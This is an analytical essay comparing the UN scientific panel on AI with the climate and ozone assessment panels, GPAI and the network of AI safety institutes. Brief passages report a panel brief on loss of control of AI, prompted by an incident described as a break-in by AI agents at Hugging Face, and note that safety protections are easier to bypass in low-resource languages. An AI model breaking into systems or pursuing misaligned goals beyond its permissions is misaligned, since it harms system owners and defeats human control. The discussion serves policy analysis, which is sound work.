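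The groups' small size is the weakest part of the design. The group on security, systems and the environment had to cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and the electricity use of data centres, and five or six people are unlikely to include more than one or two specialists in each. Open drafts help only if another of the panel's 40 members knows the subject. The resolution lets the panel consult outsiders, but Bengio told the Assembly that a mechanism for doing so was still only a possibility.

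UN staff helped the panel's members. Three people from the United Nations University supported the editing and drafting, and nine others, from bodies such as UNESCO and the UN human rights office, served as rapporteurs. According to the report, the drafting staff answered to the panel on content and to their university only on administration. The report contains no similar statement about the rapporteurs, whose employers have AI programmes of their own.

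### Ethics, education and verification

At least three of the seven groups deal with ethics, though none has it as its main subject. The human rights group covers discrimination and access to justice. The group on flourishing and autonomy covers children's safety and people's emotional dependence on chatbots, and the governance group looks at codes of ethics among other instruments. Ressa told the Assembly that human rights cut across the whole report. This division lets the groups study ethical questions alongside the facts they depend on. It is less suited to a question that belongs to all three groups, such as which decisions officials may never leave to an AI system, because no group has the task of answering it. The panel could not recommend an answer in any case, because under its mandate its reports must be relevant to policy without prescribing any.

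The second group covers education as one of four fields in which people use AI, which mostly means AI in schools. The panel's findings on teaching people about AI are modest. Ressa read the delegates a line saying that AI literacy courses should suit the learner's age, education and culture. The European Union suggested nine topics for separate briefs, including education, but neither of the two briefs the panel has published since then is on education.

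Training officials, which an AI agreement would need most, is closer to capacity building. In June, Bengio included capacity building in the name of the seventh group, but the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page uses "governance" instead in its title for the same theme. The text still covers capacity building. The panel criticises existing measures of capacity for counting investments, training programmes and institutions without measuring whether people have become more capable. An education group could take that as a warning against reporting only how many civil servants had taken its course.

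No group covers verification, and the panel has no commitments to verify. The seventh group's work on evaluation comes closest. In its part of the report, the group argues that testers should examine the whole system in use, including its tools and users, because tests of the model alone miss too much. This would help a verification group decide what to measure. But evaluation measures what an AI system can do, and a party that has broken an agreement may have reason to hide the system altogether. The panel summarises published research, which would reveal little about a hidden system.

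The resolution also limits the panel to the non-military domain. The report therefore leaves out military AI, autonomous weapons and the military aspects of malicious use of chemical and biological technology. When Russia asked about military applications in June, Bengio replied that the mandate excluded them, though the panel could discuss criminal or terrorist use of the same abilities. A scientific summary can keep to this limit, but a verification group could hardly do so, because a military data centre can hold the same chips as a civilian one.

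### The report and the briefs

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the yearly UN forum created by the same resolution. According to the FAQ, the panel was to produce an annual report for that meeting. The co-chairs called the report preliminary because time was short, and the first annual report is now due for the next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

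The report has 58 pages and 386 references. It opens with a chapter that combines the findings, followed by a chapter for each of the seven themes. Its main message is that governments need evidence before they act, but may be too late by the time the evidence is clear. The panel calls this an evidence dilemma. It also found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15%, and that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most advanced models. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, few of which include a way to measure whether they work.

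The last chapter lists questions that scientists can't yet answer with confidence, including whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies, how it will affect jobs, and how much it increases the danger of deliberately caused pandemics. This list may be as useful to governments as the findings, because it can help them decide which research to fund.

In July the panel named the environment, child safety and governance instruments among the likely subjects of its thematic briefs, the shorter papers that the resolution allows. The first brief, issued on 21 September, instead dealt with the break-in that summer by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), describes three conditions for losing control of AI: a misaligned goal,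 the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. Bengio said that all three had occurred together in a real system. The panel found no assurance that people can reliably control AI agents today. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not consider the uncertainty reassuring.

The same brief discusses incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, and suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. This brings the brief closer to verification than any of the seven themes are. The panel released it as an advance unedited version about two months after the incident, which a body that had to wait for a conference to assign the topic could not have done.

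A second brief, on capacity building, followed in November, shortly before a UN summit on AI safety in Barbados. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports the brief's central finding that countries can benefit from AI without building the most powerful models. They can use existing systems, adapt open ones or build narrower ones for particular tasks. The panel considered data both the most reusable investment and the scarcest. The UN Innovation Network's summary, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, adds that users can bypass safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. Countries can test for such weaknesses with questions written by native speakers, and a course for officials could include this exercise.

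### Did consensus produce a minimum of concern?

Ressa told the Assembly that 40 scientists who have to agree will settle on moderate positions, so the July report would contain "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". If she is right, governments should assume that the members have greater concerns than those in the report.

The co-chairs' own statements are weak evidence for this. In Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio warns that science can't guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its abilities grow. Ressa says that on the present course humanity will fail to realize the gains AI promises. Ressa's warning goes further than the report, which treats large benefits as possible with good governance. Bengio's hardly does, because the negotiation left the most alarming subject in the report. The executive summary refers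 to possible "catastrophic outcomes" and states that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking.

In its disclaimer, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes a broad consensus and does not expect any of its 40 members to endorse every point. It therefore does not claim to have included only what all members accept, and some sentences may be more alarming than a particular member would like. The panel has not said how many objections it took to remove a sentence.

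The need for consensus probably weakened the report's hopeful claims too. The panel declined to say that AI will raise productivity across the economy, although many studies find gains in single tasks. A government that assumes the report understates the risks because the panel had to compromise has nearly as good a reason to assume that it understates the benefits.

The idea of a floor also assumes that the members' concerns differ only in degree, which doesn't fit a criticism in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026). Salvaggio compares the panel's definition of AI with earlier ones from the OECD and the European Union and finds that it makes the people who design and develop the systems less visible. Salvaggio acknowledges that one passage of the report attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions, but thinks the definition undermines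 it. On that reading, agreement made the report somewhat less clear about who is responsible, and readers can't correct for this by assuming that the members are a bit more worried than the report suggests.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel's report gives too much prominence to the most advanced AI and to catastrophe, and too little to the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause. They note that these priorities resemble the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. The references offer slight support for this. The panel's best-known message, the evidence dilemma, did not originate with its 40 members, and the panel cites it to the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chaired. However, a body that summarises research would be expected to use a large earlier summary,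 and Ressa openly told the Assembly that the panel had relied on it.

On balance, Ressa's claim is plausible for particular contested sentences but doubtful for the report as a whole. A further reason for doubt is that the same 40 people, working under the same procedures, took a stronger position on loss of control in the September brief, less than three months after the report. New evidence seems to have mattered more than the need to agree.

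### The dispute over independence

At the launch in July, Secretary-General António Guterres called the panel "fully independent", according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). A week later, Tucker and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden replied that the report did not establish this. They looked for independence from both governments and industry, and stressed that they had found no evidence of capture. One of them, Dignum, was not hostile to the idea of the panel, having sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it.

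States appointed the panel's members, and the panel has to report in time for a meeting of states. Tucker and colleagues thought it unclear whether governments could also filter the text, as they do when they approve the climate panel's summary line by line. According to the UN's FAQ, the panel's findings "are not subject to UN review or approval", and the secretariat does not direct the scientific work. Members have also promised not to take instructions from any government. Tucker and colleagues would still like a firmer separation, because the secretariat belongs to the UN's digital technology office, which promotes its own policies.

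Removing governments entirely would be a mistake. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, says that scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible, but governments need assessments that take account of political realities. In Oweke's view, an institution that fails to balance these needs loses its authority.

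The critics have a better case on industry and money. The panel thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with money from the technology sector, for financial and in-kind contributions. Tucker and colleagues point out that it gives no amounts or conditions and does not separate financial contributions from in-kind ones. Readers can't tell, for instance, whether Spain paid for the Madrid meeting that produced the editorial group. The resolution encourages voluntary contributions "that are made public in the interest of full transparency". A list of names arguably satisfies that wording, but full transparency would normally include the amounts. The question will come up again, since Bengio asked the delegates to fund more in-person meetings.

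Under the resolution, members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest when they are nominated and throughout their term. The panel relies on this rule when it describes its safeguards, but the rule does not require publication, and the panel has not published the declarations. The European Medicines Agency has a public database of its experts' declarations, while the climate panel keeps them confidential but has a standing committee that reviews them. Tucker and colleagues want both publication and a committee that can require a member to withdraw from a discussion.

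In June, the European Union had asked how the panel managed conflicts of interest in practice, given that many members had links to technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes. Pakistan also called for safeguards against the influence of large companies. Ressa replied that the membership was balanced, that members served as individuals and drafted collectively, and that the panel stayed in contact with every region. Collective drafting does offer some protection, because a member who softened a passage to suit an employer would have to get it past 39 others. But none of these four points is a procedure for handling a conflict once a member has declared it.

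Such a procedure matters more in small groups. Morse and colleagues would have allowed up to three experts with industry ties in a working group of 15 to 20. In a group of five or six, one such expert has a similar share of any vote and may be the only person who knows the subject well.

Ressa also said that any member can register an objection to a wording and that the dissent stays visible. It may be visible to other members in the drafts, but Tucker and colleagues found that disagreement was smoothed over in the published report, although the panel's mandate includes recording it. They asked the panel to print the competing scientific views and state how strong the evidence is for each. This would take little work and would let outsiders test the claim about a floor of concern.

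They make a related complaint about the panel's evidence. The panel warns that AI developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet its own findings on what AI can do rely on evidence from developers and people close to them. The panel can hardly avoid this at present because companies control access to the most advanced models, but it could mark which findings depend on such evidence.

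The General Assembly can change the panel's rules in its 2027–28 session, when it reviews the UN's wider agreement on digital cooperation, and may then decide whether the panel's terms of reference continue at all. This review comes before the members' three-year terms end in early 2029, so the panel's first full annual report will also be, in effect, its case for continuing.

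## The climate and ozone panels

Two sets of expert bodies have advised governments on the atmosphere since around 1990. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) divides its work by academic discipline. It takes six or seven years to complete a full assessment, and governments approve the summaries line by line. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has three panels. One divides its work by industry and can answer a question from the parties within a year. The parties can't edit its answer, though they are free to ignore it.

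### The climate panel's working groups

The IPCC's members are governments, but volunteer scientists write its reports. They assess published research and do no original research for the panel. Working Group I covers the physical science of climate change, Working Group II covers its impacts and how people can adapt, and Working Group III covers mitigation, which mostly means cutting emissions. Each group has two co-chairs, an elected bureau and a technical support unit. The unit is a small paid staff that organises the work and prepares the text for publication. These units have little spare capacity. According to the IPCC's *Progress Report AR6 WGI* (2022), final production of the physical science report ran late because its support staff were busy at the other two groups' approval sessions.

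A separate task force, also with two co-chairs, writes the methods that countries use to calculate their greenhouse gas emissions. This is the closest the IPCC comes to verification, but the task force does not check any country's figures. An AI agreement would need a similar set of methods before anyone could compare two countries' declarations of computing power.

Each report starts with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline. Governments then agree the outline, schedule and budget. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the working group's bureau chooses from the nominees and other experts whose publications it knows. The IPCC's procedures (2013) call for a range of views, and for at least one author from a developing country and normally two or more. Rich countries still have an advantage because, as *Order of scientific assessment* explains, many of them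 have staff and established channels for finding candidates. According to the IPCC, 41% of the experts selected for the sixth assessment's physical science report came from developing countries and economies in transition.

Outside experts review the first draft. Experts and governments review the second, along with a draft of the summary for policymakers. Governments comment on the summary again before they meet to approve it. Authors must reply in writing to every comment on the first two drafts. The table shows the scale of this work in the sixth assessment. The comment counts come from an IPCC fact sheet (2024). The panel announced the other numbers at each launch. *IPCC AR6 made easy*, a guide from the German climate service centre GERICS, and NF-POGO Alumni, an ocean science network, repeat these numbers for the first two groups.

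| Working group | Authors | Studies | Review comments | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: physical science | 234 from 66 countries | Over 14,000 | 78,007 | August 2021 |
| II: impacts and adaptation | 270 from 67 countries | Over 34,000 | 62,418 | February 2022 |
| III: mitigation | 278 from 65 countries | Over 18,000 | 59,212 | April 2022 |

The physical science group wrote about 320 replies per author. The whole cycle produced six reports and took almost 1,000 authors and seven years, according to Carbon Brief's *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades*.

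Governments approve the summary line by line, consulting the authors to make sure that it still matches the chapters. Approval formally takes place in a session of the working group, but every government can attend, so the full panel can't change the wording afterwards. Governments only "accept" the chapters, which means they consider them comprehensive, objective and balanced without having discussed each line. The authors may then alter a chapter to make it consistent with the approved summary, but they have to list the changes.

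### Subjects that belong to several disciplines

Some subjects, such as removing carbon dioxide from the air, belong to all three groups. Governments could do this by planting forests, or by burning crops for energy and burying the carbon. The physical science group has to assess how oceans and soils would respond, the impacts group the effects on farmland and wildlife, and the mitigation group the cost. A minister deciding whether to pay for such a scheme has to combine three accounts written by different people and published months apart. Under the panel's rules, authors should cross-check shared subjects with the other groups, but nobody is responsible for the combined answer.

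Repetition occurs within a single group too. In *Review of the references of the WG1 contribution to the AR6*, Chavelli found 18,030 entries in the reference lists of the physical science chapters but only 13,487 different works, so about a quarter of the entries repeat a work cited in another chapter. Much of this is harmless, since a good study of ocean heat may matter to several chapters, but it means several teams read and judged the same papers.

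Working in parallel also leaves gaps. Ideally, the impacts group would start from the physical science group's newest projections, but it can't wait for them, and impact studies take years to catch up with new climate models. In the sixth assessment, the group relied largely on studies that used the previous generation of models. All three groups are needed to work out how much harm a faster cut in emissions would prevent, and at what cost, and each can easily leave part of that work to the others.

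The synthesis report is meant to fix this. The panel's chair leads a writing team, which condenses the three reports and any special reports into 30 to 50 pages and a summary of 5 to 10. Governments approve the summary line by line and adopt the longer text section by section, which takes five to seven working days. The team can resolve contradictions and combine related findings, but it may use only what is in the finished reports, so it can't fill a gap that all three groups left. The editorial group of the UN's AI panel had an easier job, because it could still ask the working groups for missing text. The synthesis report also comes late. The sixth assessment's appeared in March 2023, 19 months after the physical science report.

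### The seventh assessment's missing timetable

Governments have not yet agreed when the seventh assessment will appear, although its authors are already drafting it. By October 2026, governments had failed to agree on a timeline at six in-person meetings in a row, the latest in Addis Ababa, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Some governments want all three reports in time for the global stocktake, a review of collective progress under the Paris Agreement that ends at a UN climate summit in late 2028. They include many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries, according to Basu (2026), in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted, arguing that a slower schedule would protect scientific rigour, ease the burden of reviewing and let more countries take part.

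Delegates in Addis Ababa cut the scheduling options from seven to four, which are listed in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026). Under two of them, all three reports would appear between April and October 2028. Under the others, the mitigation report would follow in February or July 2029, and in the slowest case the impacts report would slip to April 2029. The schedules differ by at most ten months, and governments have argued over the timing for almost three years. Under all four options, only the physical science report would be ready before the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028. On the two fastest schedules, the other two reports could still inform the political negotiations at the end of that year.

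The dispute nearly stopped the work, because governments had not agreed a budget either. At a resumed online session, they agreed the 2027 budget early on 4 December 2026 and deferred the timetable to a meeting in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Jim Skea, the panel's chair, had said in April that publishing everything by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. If Skea was right, the deferral has given those who wanted a slower timetable most of what they sought. Robert Vautard, a co-chair of Working Group I, called the panel's announcement "optimistic" and even "misleading", because work can continue only under very difficult conditions.

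A government that dislikes what a report is likely to contain can withhold agreement on the date instead of contesting the science. The UN's AI panel is less exposed to this because it has to report every year.

### The ozone panels

The Montreal Protocol has three panels. One covers the science of the ozone layer, and another covers how its loss affects health and the environment. The third, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), studies whether industry can replace the harmful chemicals and at what cost. Each panel writes a full assessment every four years, and a joint synthesis follows. The next assessments are due at the end of December 2026.

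TEAP also answers specific questions from the parties. In July 2026 they discussed its estimate of how much money the treaty's fund for developing countries would need for 2027 to 2029. They asked for further analysis before negotiating the sum in November, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental talks. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) records that the parties also considered a fire-fighting gas used in aircraft and the propellants in inhalers at the same meeting.

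Five committees work under TEAP, on refrigeration, foams, fire suppression, medical and chemical uses, and the fumigant methyl bromide. Their terms of reference are in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIV/8*. TEAP has 18 to 22 members and each committee has about 20. Around half should come from developing countries. The parties appoint TEAP's members, who include the two co-chairs of every committee. The co-chairs then choose the rest of their committee, with each expert's government consulted on the nomination.

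If a question crosses several industries, TEAP can create a temporary group, normally for no more than a year. The task force that wrote the 2026 funding estimate included people from at least four of the five committees, as well as outside consultants, according to TEAP (2026). This seems to handle shared subjects better than the IPCC's synthesis does, because the specialists work together from the start. However, it suits questions with a clear boundary and might not work for an entire field of science.

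Members of all these groups serve in a personal capacity, and none may represent a party while serving. The groups work by consensus and must record minority views. TEAP may comment on a committee's report but must pass it to the parties unchanged, except for editorial and factual corrections that the committee's co-chairs have accepted. TEAP may not recommend policy or judge a country's plans.

### Methyl bromide for a strawberry nursery

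Farmers use methyl bromide to kill pests in soil and stored crops. The Montreal Protocol required developed countries to stop producing and importing it by 2005, and developing countries by 2015. The protocol exempts quarantine treatments, use as a raw material and uses that the parties accept as critical. A country that wants a critical-use exemption must show that it has no technically and economically feasible alternative and that existing stocks can't meet the need.

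In 2024 only Canada applied, asking for 2.850 tonnes of methyl bromide to treat the soil of a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island in 2025. According to TEAP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024), the methyl bromide committee's 18 members, none of them Canadian, updated their declarations of interest in February, sent Canada questions, and met in Ho Chi Minh City for four days in March.

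Canada replied that the provincial government did not allow the main alternative fumigants, because they might contaminate groundwater, and that growing the plants without soil would be difficult and expensive on a larger scale. The members accepted this and provisionally recommended the full 2.850 tonnes by consensus, with no recusals or minority views.

Slides from TEAP (2024) show that the committee presented the request to a working group of the parties in Montreal in July. A final report followed in August. At their annual meeting that autumn, the parties permitted 2.85 tonnes, minus any available stocks, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8*. Canada committed not to apply for 2026. *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?* (2025), an article on an agricultural news site, reports that Canada's pesticide regulator cancelled this use of the chemical in June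 2025.

A decision of the parties still has to become national law. For example, in October 2015 the US EPA issued a rule, *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2015), to apply a decision the parties had made eleven months earlier.

Canada got everything it asked for, but that has not been the rule. TEAP's record of past requests includes large cuts, especially for developing countries.

| Applicant and year of use | Requested (tonnes) | Granted (tonnes) | Share granted |
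|---|---|---|---|
| All developed countries, 2005 | 18,704 | 16,050 | 86% |
| United States, 2005 | 10,754 | 9,553 | 89% |
| European Community, 2007 | 1,240 | 689 | 56% |
| Argentina, 2015 | 245 | 134 | 55% |
| Canada, 2023 | 5.017 | 4.650 | 93% |
| Canada, 2025 | 2.850 | 2.850 | 100% |

The fall from more than 18,000 tonnes to less than three is impressive, but the parties granted over 16,000 tonnes for the year in which developed countries were supposed to have stopped. The system also had a weakness in verification. American companies held 12,994 tonnes of methyl bromide in 2004, more than the whole US exemption for 2005. That figure appeared on a US government website in September 2006, long after the parties had granted the exemption. The committee has pointed out that stocks are private property and may not be available to the farmers who need them. That may explain the American case,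 but the committee could hardly have tested that explanation without the figure.

The committee thinks unreported stocks may amount to about 1,000 tonnes, roughly 350 times what Canada requested. It has repeatedly suggested that all parties report their stocks, but only those applying for exemptions have to. As a result, the committee reviews one nursery carefully but knows almost nothing about a much larger quantity. The same could easily happen with AI chips if experts examined every declared data centre but had no right to ask about undeclared ones.

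### Speed, engineers and conflicts of interest

Canada had its decision within a year of applying. Comparing this with the IPCC's seven years is a little unfair, because the committee had considered the same nursery many times and had to judge only one quantity, but it also handled over 140 requests for 2005. The committee is fast partly because it works in private. TEAP and its committees admit no observers and do not publish their drafts, whereas the IPCC eventually publishes its drafts along with every comment and reply. Outsiders can therefore object to a committee's mistake only after the report is published.

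TEAP also includes engineers from companies that make or use the chemicals, who can tell the other members whether a substitute works in a real factory, often before anyone has published a paper about it. IPCC authors rely mainly on published literature, nearly all of it in English. Carbon Brief's *Guest post* on the physical science report estimates that only 11 of the report's references were in other languages. An AI body that depended on journals would similarly miss much of what engineers know about training large models, because that knowledge never leaves their companies.

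An engineer might favour an employer's product, whether the old chemical or its replacement. TEAP's rules allow members to work for companies that make either, but require them to disclose their interests every year and report any material change within 30 days. The declarations are public. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Disclosure of Interest Declaration* (2026), a member from Uruguay reports more than 30 years of work on projects to eliminate methyl bromide. That experience might give someone firm views, but the rules do not treat a strong opinion as a conflict of interest.

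Members may decline to disclose commercially confidential interests if they say so, but they must then stay out of all discussion of related topics. This rule would be useful for AI, where many of the best-informed people have signed confidentiality agreements, but it would also exclude some of them from the discussions where they could help most.

Enforcement is weaker. A committee's co-chairs can exclude an ordinary member from a piece of work, but excluding a member of TEAP itself requires a three-quarters vote of the other members. TEAP had 21 members in 2024, so 15 of the remaining 20 would have had to vote for exclusion. One of TEAP's three co-chairs that year also co-chaired the methyl bromide committee, although the terms of reference discourage this, and so took part in TEAP's review of that committee's report. This dual role probably made no difference in the case of a strawberry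 nursery, but it would matter in a dispute between large companies. The IPCC has a conflict-of-interest committee, and its procedure is clearer but less public.

### Whether governments should approve the text

Supporters of line-by-line approval argue that a government can't easily dismiss a summary after its own delegates have agreed to every sentence. Morse and colleagues wanted governments to approve the UN AI panel's reports for the same reason. Delegates can also point out wording that policymakers would misunderstand. The summary must be consistent with the chapters, so governments can weaken or delete a finding but can't insert one that the evidence contradicts.

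Deletion can still do a lot of damage, however. In 2014 governments removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income from the mitigation summary, although the material stayed in the longer report. Governments can also intervene before drafting begins. *Governmental approval* describes how some have opposed terms such as "fossil fuel" in report outlines, because oil producers wanted to draw attention away from the main causes of climate change. According to *Politics of approval*, governments often receive the final draft of a summary only a day or even an hour before the session opens. A large delegation with its own scientists can cope with this much better than a delegation of two from a small island state.

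Abolishing approval would not end governments' influence. In the sixth assessment's mitigation summary, authors were more likely to accept comments from their own country's government. A survey suggests that they did this more out of concern for their careers than because of direct pressure.

The Montreal Protocol is good evidence that governments will use a report they have not approved. When the parties granted Canada's exemption, they described the committee's reports as "science-based, independent and robust" and said that all parties should strive to respect them. But the parties had set the criteria themselves and could have refused the recommendation. The stakes were also low by then, whereas the IPCC's findings affect the whole fossil fuel industry.

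Government approval therefore makes a report harder to reject but less complete. That loss of detail may be justified if an AI body wants rival governments to accept a general statement about the dangers of advanced AI. Approval would be a poor way to decide whether an inspection method can detect a hidden training run, because a government that hoped to hide one could vote on the answer.

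## The Global Partnership on AI and the network of AI safety institutes

Canada and France conceived the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) as an AI counterpart to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. It opened in 2020 with four expert groups and merged into another organisation in 2024. Governments seem to have used little of what it produced. A network of government AI safety institutes, founded in 2024, took on the much narrower task of testing AI models together. The network's results are modest, but countries can check them against one another's findings.

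### A climate panel for AI

Canada proposed an International Panel on AI in 2018, when it chaired the G7. The French government's draft organisation sheet, *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, describes how the panel would work. A steering committee of governments, companies, scientists and civil society would oversee the panel, meeting two or three times a year. Experts would work in smaller groups on topics such as governance, innovation and development, and all of them would meet once a year in a plenary to produce a report. Participating countries would also make a fairly strong commitment to "consider and advance" the panel's conclusions.

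At the 2019 G7 summit in Biarritz, every member except the United States supported the panel that became the Global Partnership on AI, according to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024). The United States joined the following year, partly to influence the panel's design and partly to build a coalition that would isolate China. The founders changed the panel's name because the Trump administration wanted no association with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

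Fourteen countries and the European Union launched GPAI in June 2020. CADE's *Global Partnership on AI launched* lists its four groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. GPAI kept innovation from the draft, narrowed governance to data governance, and no longer had a group for development. The responsible AI group came closest to an ethics group, and no group was assigned verification or education.

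### Who ran the groups and who paid

A council of governments made GPAI's major decisions. According to Digital Watch's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*, a steering committee below it, with five government members and six people from outside government, drew up the work plans and established the groups. On paper, this gave outsiders a majority on the body that decided what the experts would study.

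The working groups relied on two national research centres. CEIMIA in Montreal supported the groups on responsible AI and data governance, and Inria in Paris supported the other two. Canada and France each paid for their own centre, and Japan later funded a third in Tokyo. Brookings argues that Canada and France therefore organised all the substantive work, while the other members had no clear way to contribute and felt little ownership of the results. Governments also find it nearly impossible to give money to each other's institutions, which made it hard for a member to pay for a project elsewhere.

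The secretariat, hosted by the OECD, an economic organisation of mostly rich countries, was funded separately. By 2024 members were contributing about 54,000 euros each, or about 1.6 million euros in total if all 29 paid that amount. Brookings estimates that a new international body needs at least five to seven million dollars a year, guaranteed for five years. This comparison understates GPAI's resources because it excludes what Canada and France spent on their centres. But a group that depends on one country's budget can lose its staff when that country's priorities change, and no other member can easily take over.

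### What the groups produced

The groups could start work quickly. In July 2020, a month after its launch, GPAI created a subgroup on using AI against the pandemic. The responsible AI group absorbed the subgroup in February 2022 and took over its projects.

The data governance group dealt sensibly with a subject that concerned all of GPAI. According to the OECD's web page *Working Group on Data Governance*, the group's experts volunteered to advise projects elsewhere in GPAI, including a strategy for using AI responsibly on environmental problems, a project on social media governance and one on drug discovery. An economist or engineer in another part of GPAI could get advice on data while a project was still under way, whereas the climate panel combines its groups' findings only after they have finished.

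The same group wrote a framework paper to guide its work, and GPAI (2025) posted it on the OECD's website in May 2025. The paper describes the four groups as if they were still operating separately, although the merger had happened ten months earlier. Its central aim is for people to collect, use, share and delete data in ways consistent with human rights, innovation and economic growth, among other things. Few governments would object to this aim or have to change anything because of it.

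GPAI's experts covered all four groups in their annual report for 2022 and called it "vital that Members translate the research herein into practical action". This suggests that member governments were not already using the experts' work.

Brookings attributes the problem to a misunderstanding about GPAI's mission. Many experts had joined to recommend policies, but the United States and some large European countries insisted from the outset that policy belonged to government officials meeting elsewhere. They wanted GPAI to supply practical tools for carrying out that policy. As a result, the experts were frustrated and GPAI produced few useful outputs. Its clearest success was diplomatic, as its membership grew from 15 to 29 in four years.

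Brookings gives no count to support its broad judgement that GPAI had "few useful outputs". Its comparison with the OECD's own expert network, ONE AI, is more convincing. ONE AI drew on the same sort of experts as GPAI, and over the same period it helped the OECD produce a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems and a way of tracking AI incidents. The main difference seems to be that the OECD already had a committee of government officials waiting for these products, whereas GPAI's groups had to find someone to use their reports after writing them.

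### The merger with the OECD

The OECD's agreement to host GPAI's secretariat was due to end in December 2023. Members failed to negotiate a replacement and extended the agreement by six months. A small group of interested members then met five times and offered two options, a secretariat outside the OECD or a merger with the OECD's work on AI. GPAI's executive council chose the merger in March 2024. It approved the final plan on 26 June and gave ministers two days to comment, with silence counting as consent. The hosting agreement expired on 30 June.

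In July 2024, the OECD announced a partnership of 44 countries under the GPAI name (OECD, 2024). GPAI's plan (2024) gives all members equal standing in a plenary that meets at least twice a year and decides by consensus. Members outside the OECD would pay an annual fee of 20,000 euros.

The plan pools GPAI's four groups with six from the OECD, which covered data and privacy, an AI index, risk and accountability, AI futures, AI incidents, and computing and the climate. The secretariat was to look for gaps and duplication. Both sides had a group on data, which was an obvious overlap. The groups' co-chairs sit on a steering group that prepares the plenary's decisions, and attend the plenary without a vote.

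The merger also changed who writes the reports. The secretariat now drafts an outline with the relevant experts, invites comments from the steering group and the plenary, and writes the full text in consultation with the experts. The plenary must then approve it. Experts can still run their own projects under a related brand, but the partnership does not pay for them, and members have three weeks to comment on each proposal.

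This largely solves the old problem of reports that no government had asked for, but it also lets each of the 44 countries block a report that carries the GPAI name. A group studying how governments misuse AI, for example, would need those governments to approve its findings.

The AI futures group continued after the merger. *GPAI and OECD AI Groups Merge*, an article by the company Emerj, whose head belongs to the OECD's expert network, describes a meeting where members discussed what to study next. There is less evidence of activity by the older GPAI groups. The OECD's web page *Working Group on Responsible AI* now archives that group's reports, with a disclaimer that member governments did not have to approve them.

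### The network of institutes

Nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). China is not a member. The institutes have their own technical staff and can run experiments, whereas GPAI's groups depended on outside experts with other jobs.

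The network's joint tests have worked much like temporary working groups, each with a lead, a task and an end. The United States, Britain and Singapore led a pilot in late 2024. Singapore, Japan and Britain led a test of safeguards in different languages in early 2025, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). In a test of AI agents that summer, Singapore led the work on fraud and data leaks, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity.

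In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) dates the announcement to 8 December and reports that Britain's institute became the coordinator. The new name describes the joint tests better but commits the members to less. The members' independence is also limited. NIST (2026), the agency that houses the American member, stated that it would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement.

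The network still has the same ten members. At a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, they presented their first joint guide, described in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). They also divided some open questions among themselves. Singapore wrote about testing whole AI systems instead of models alone, Canada about what testers should publish, and France about what to prioritise when money and time are short. The network is due to focus next on best practice for testing agents.

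*Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is meant for independent testers and covers automated tests of what a model can do. It leaves out agents, attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, tests of how a model is inclined to behave, and the interpretation of results. This limited scope probably made it easier for ten governments to agree, but it excludes most of what an inspector would want to know.

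### One model, three sets of scores

In the pilot, American, British and Singaporean testers ran Meta's Llama 3.1 405B through the same public question sets. Meta had published the model, so no institute needed special access. The testers knew the question sets were too easy to reveal much about the model, but they wanted to see whether their results would match. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes reported the scores in *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

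| Tester | School maths (% correct) | Reading comprehension (score out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |
| Britain | 94.8 | 73.3 |
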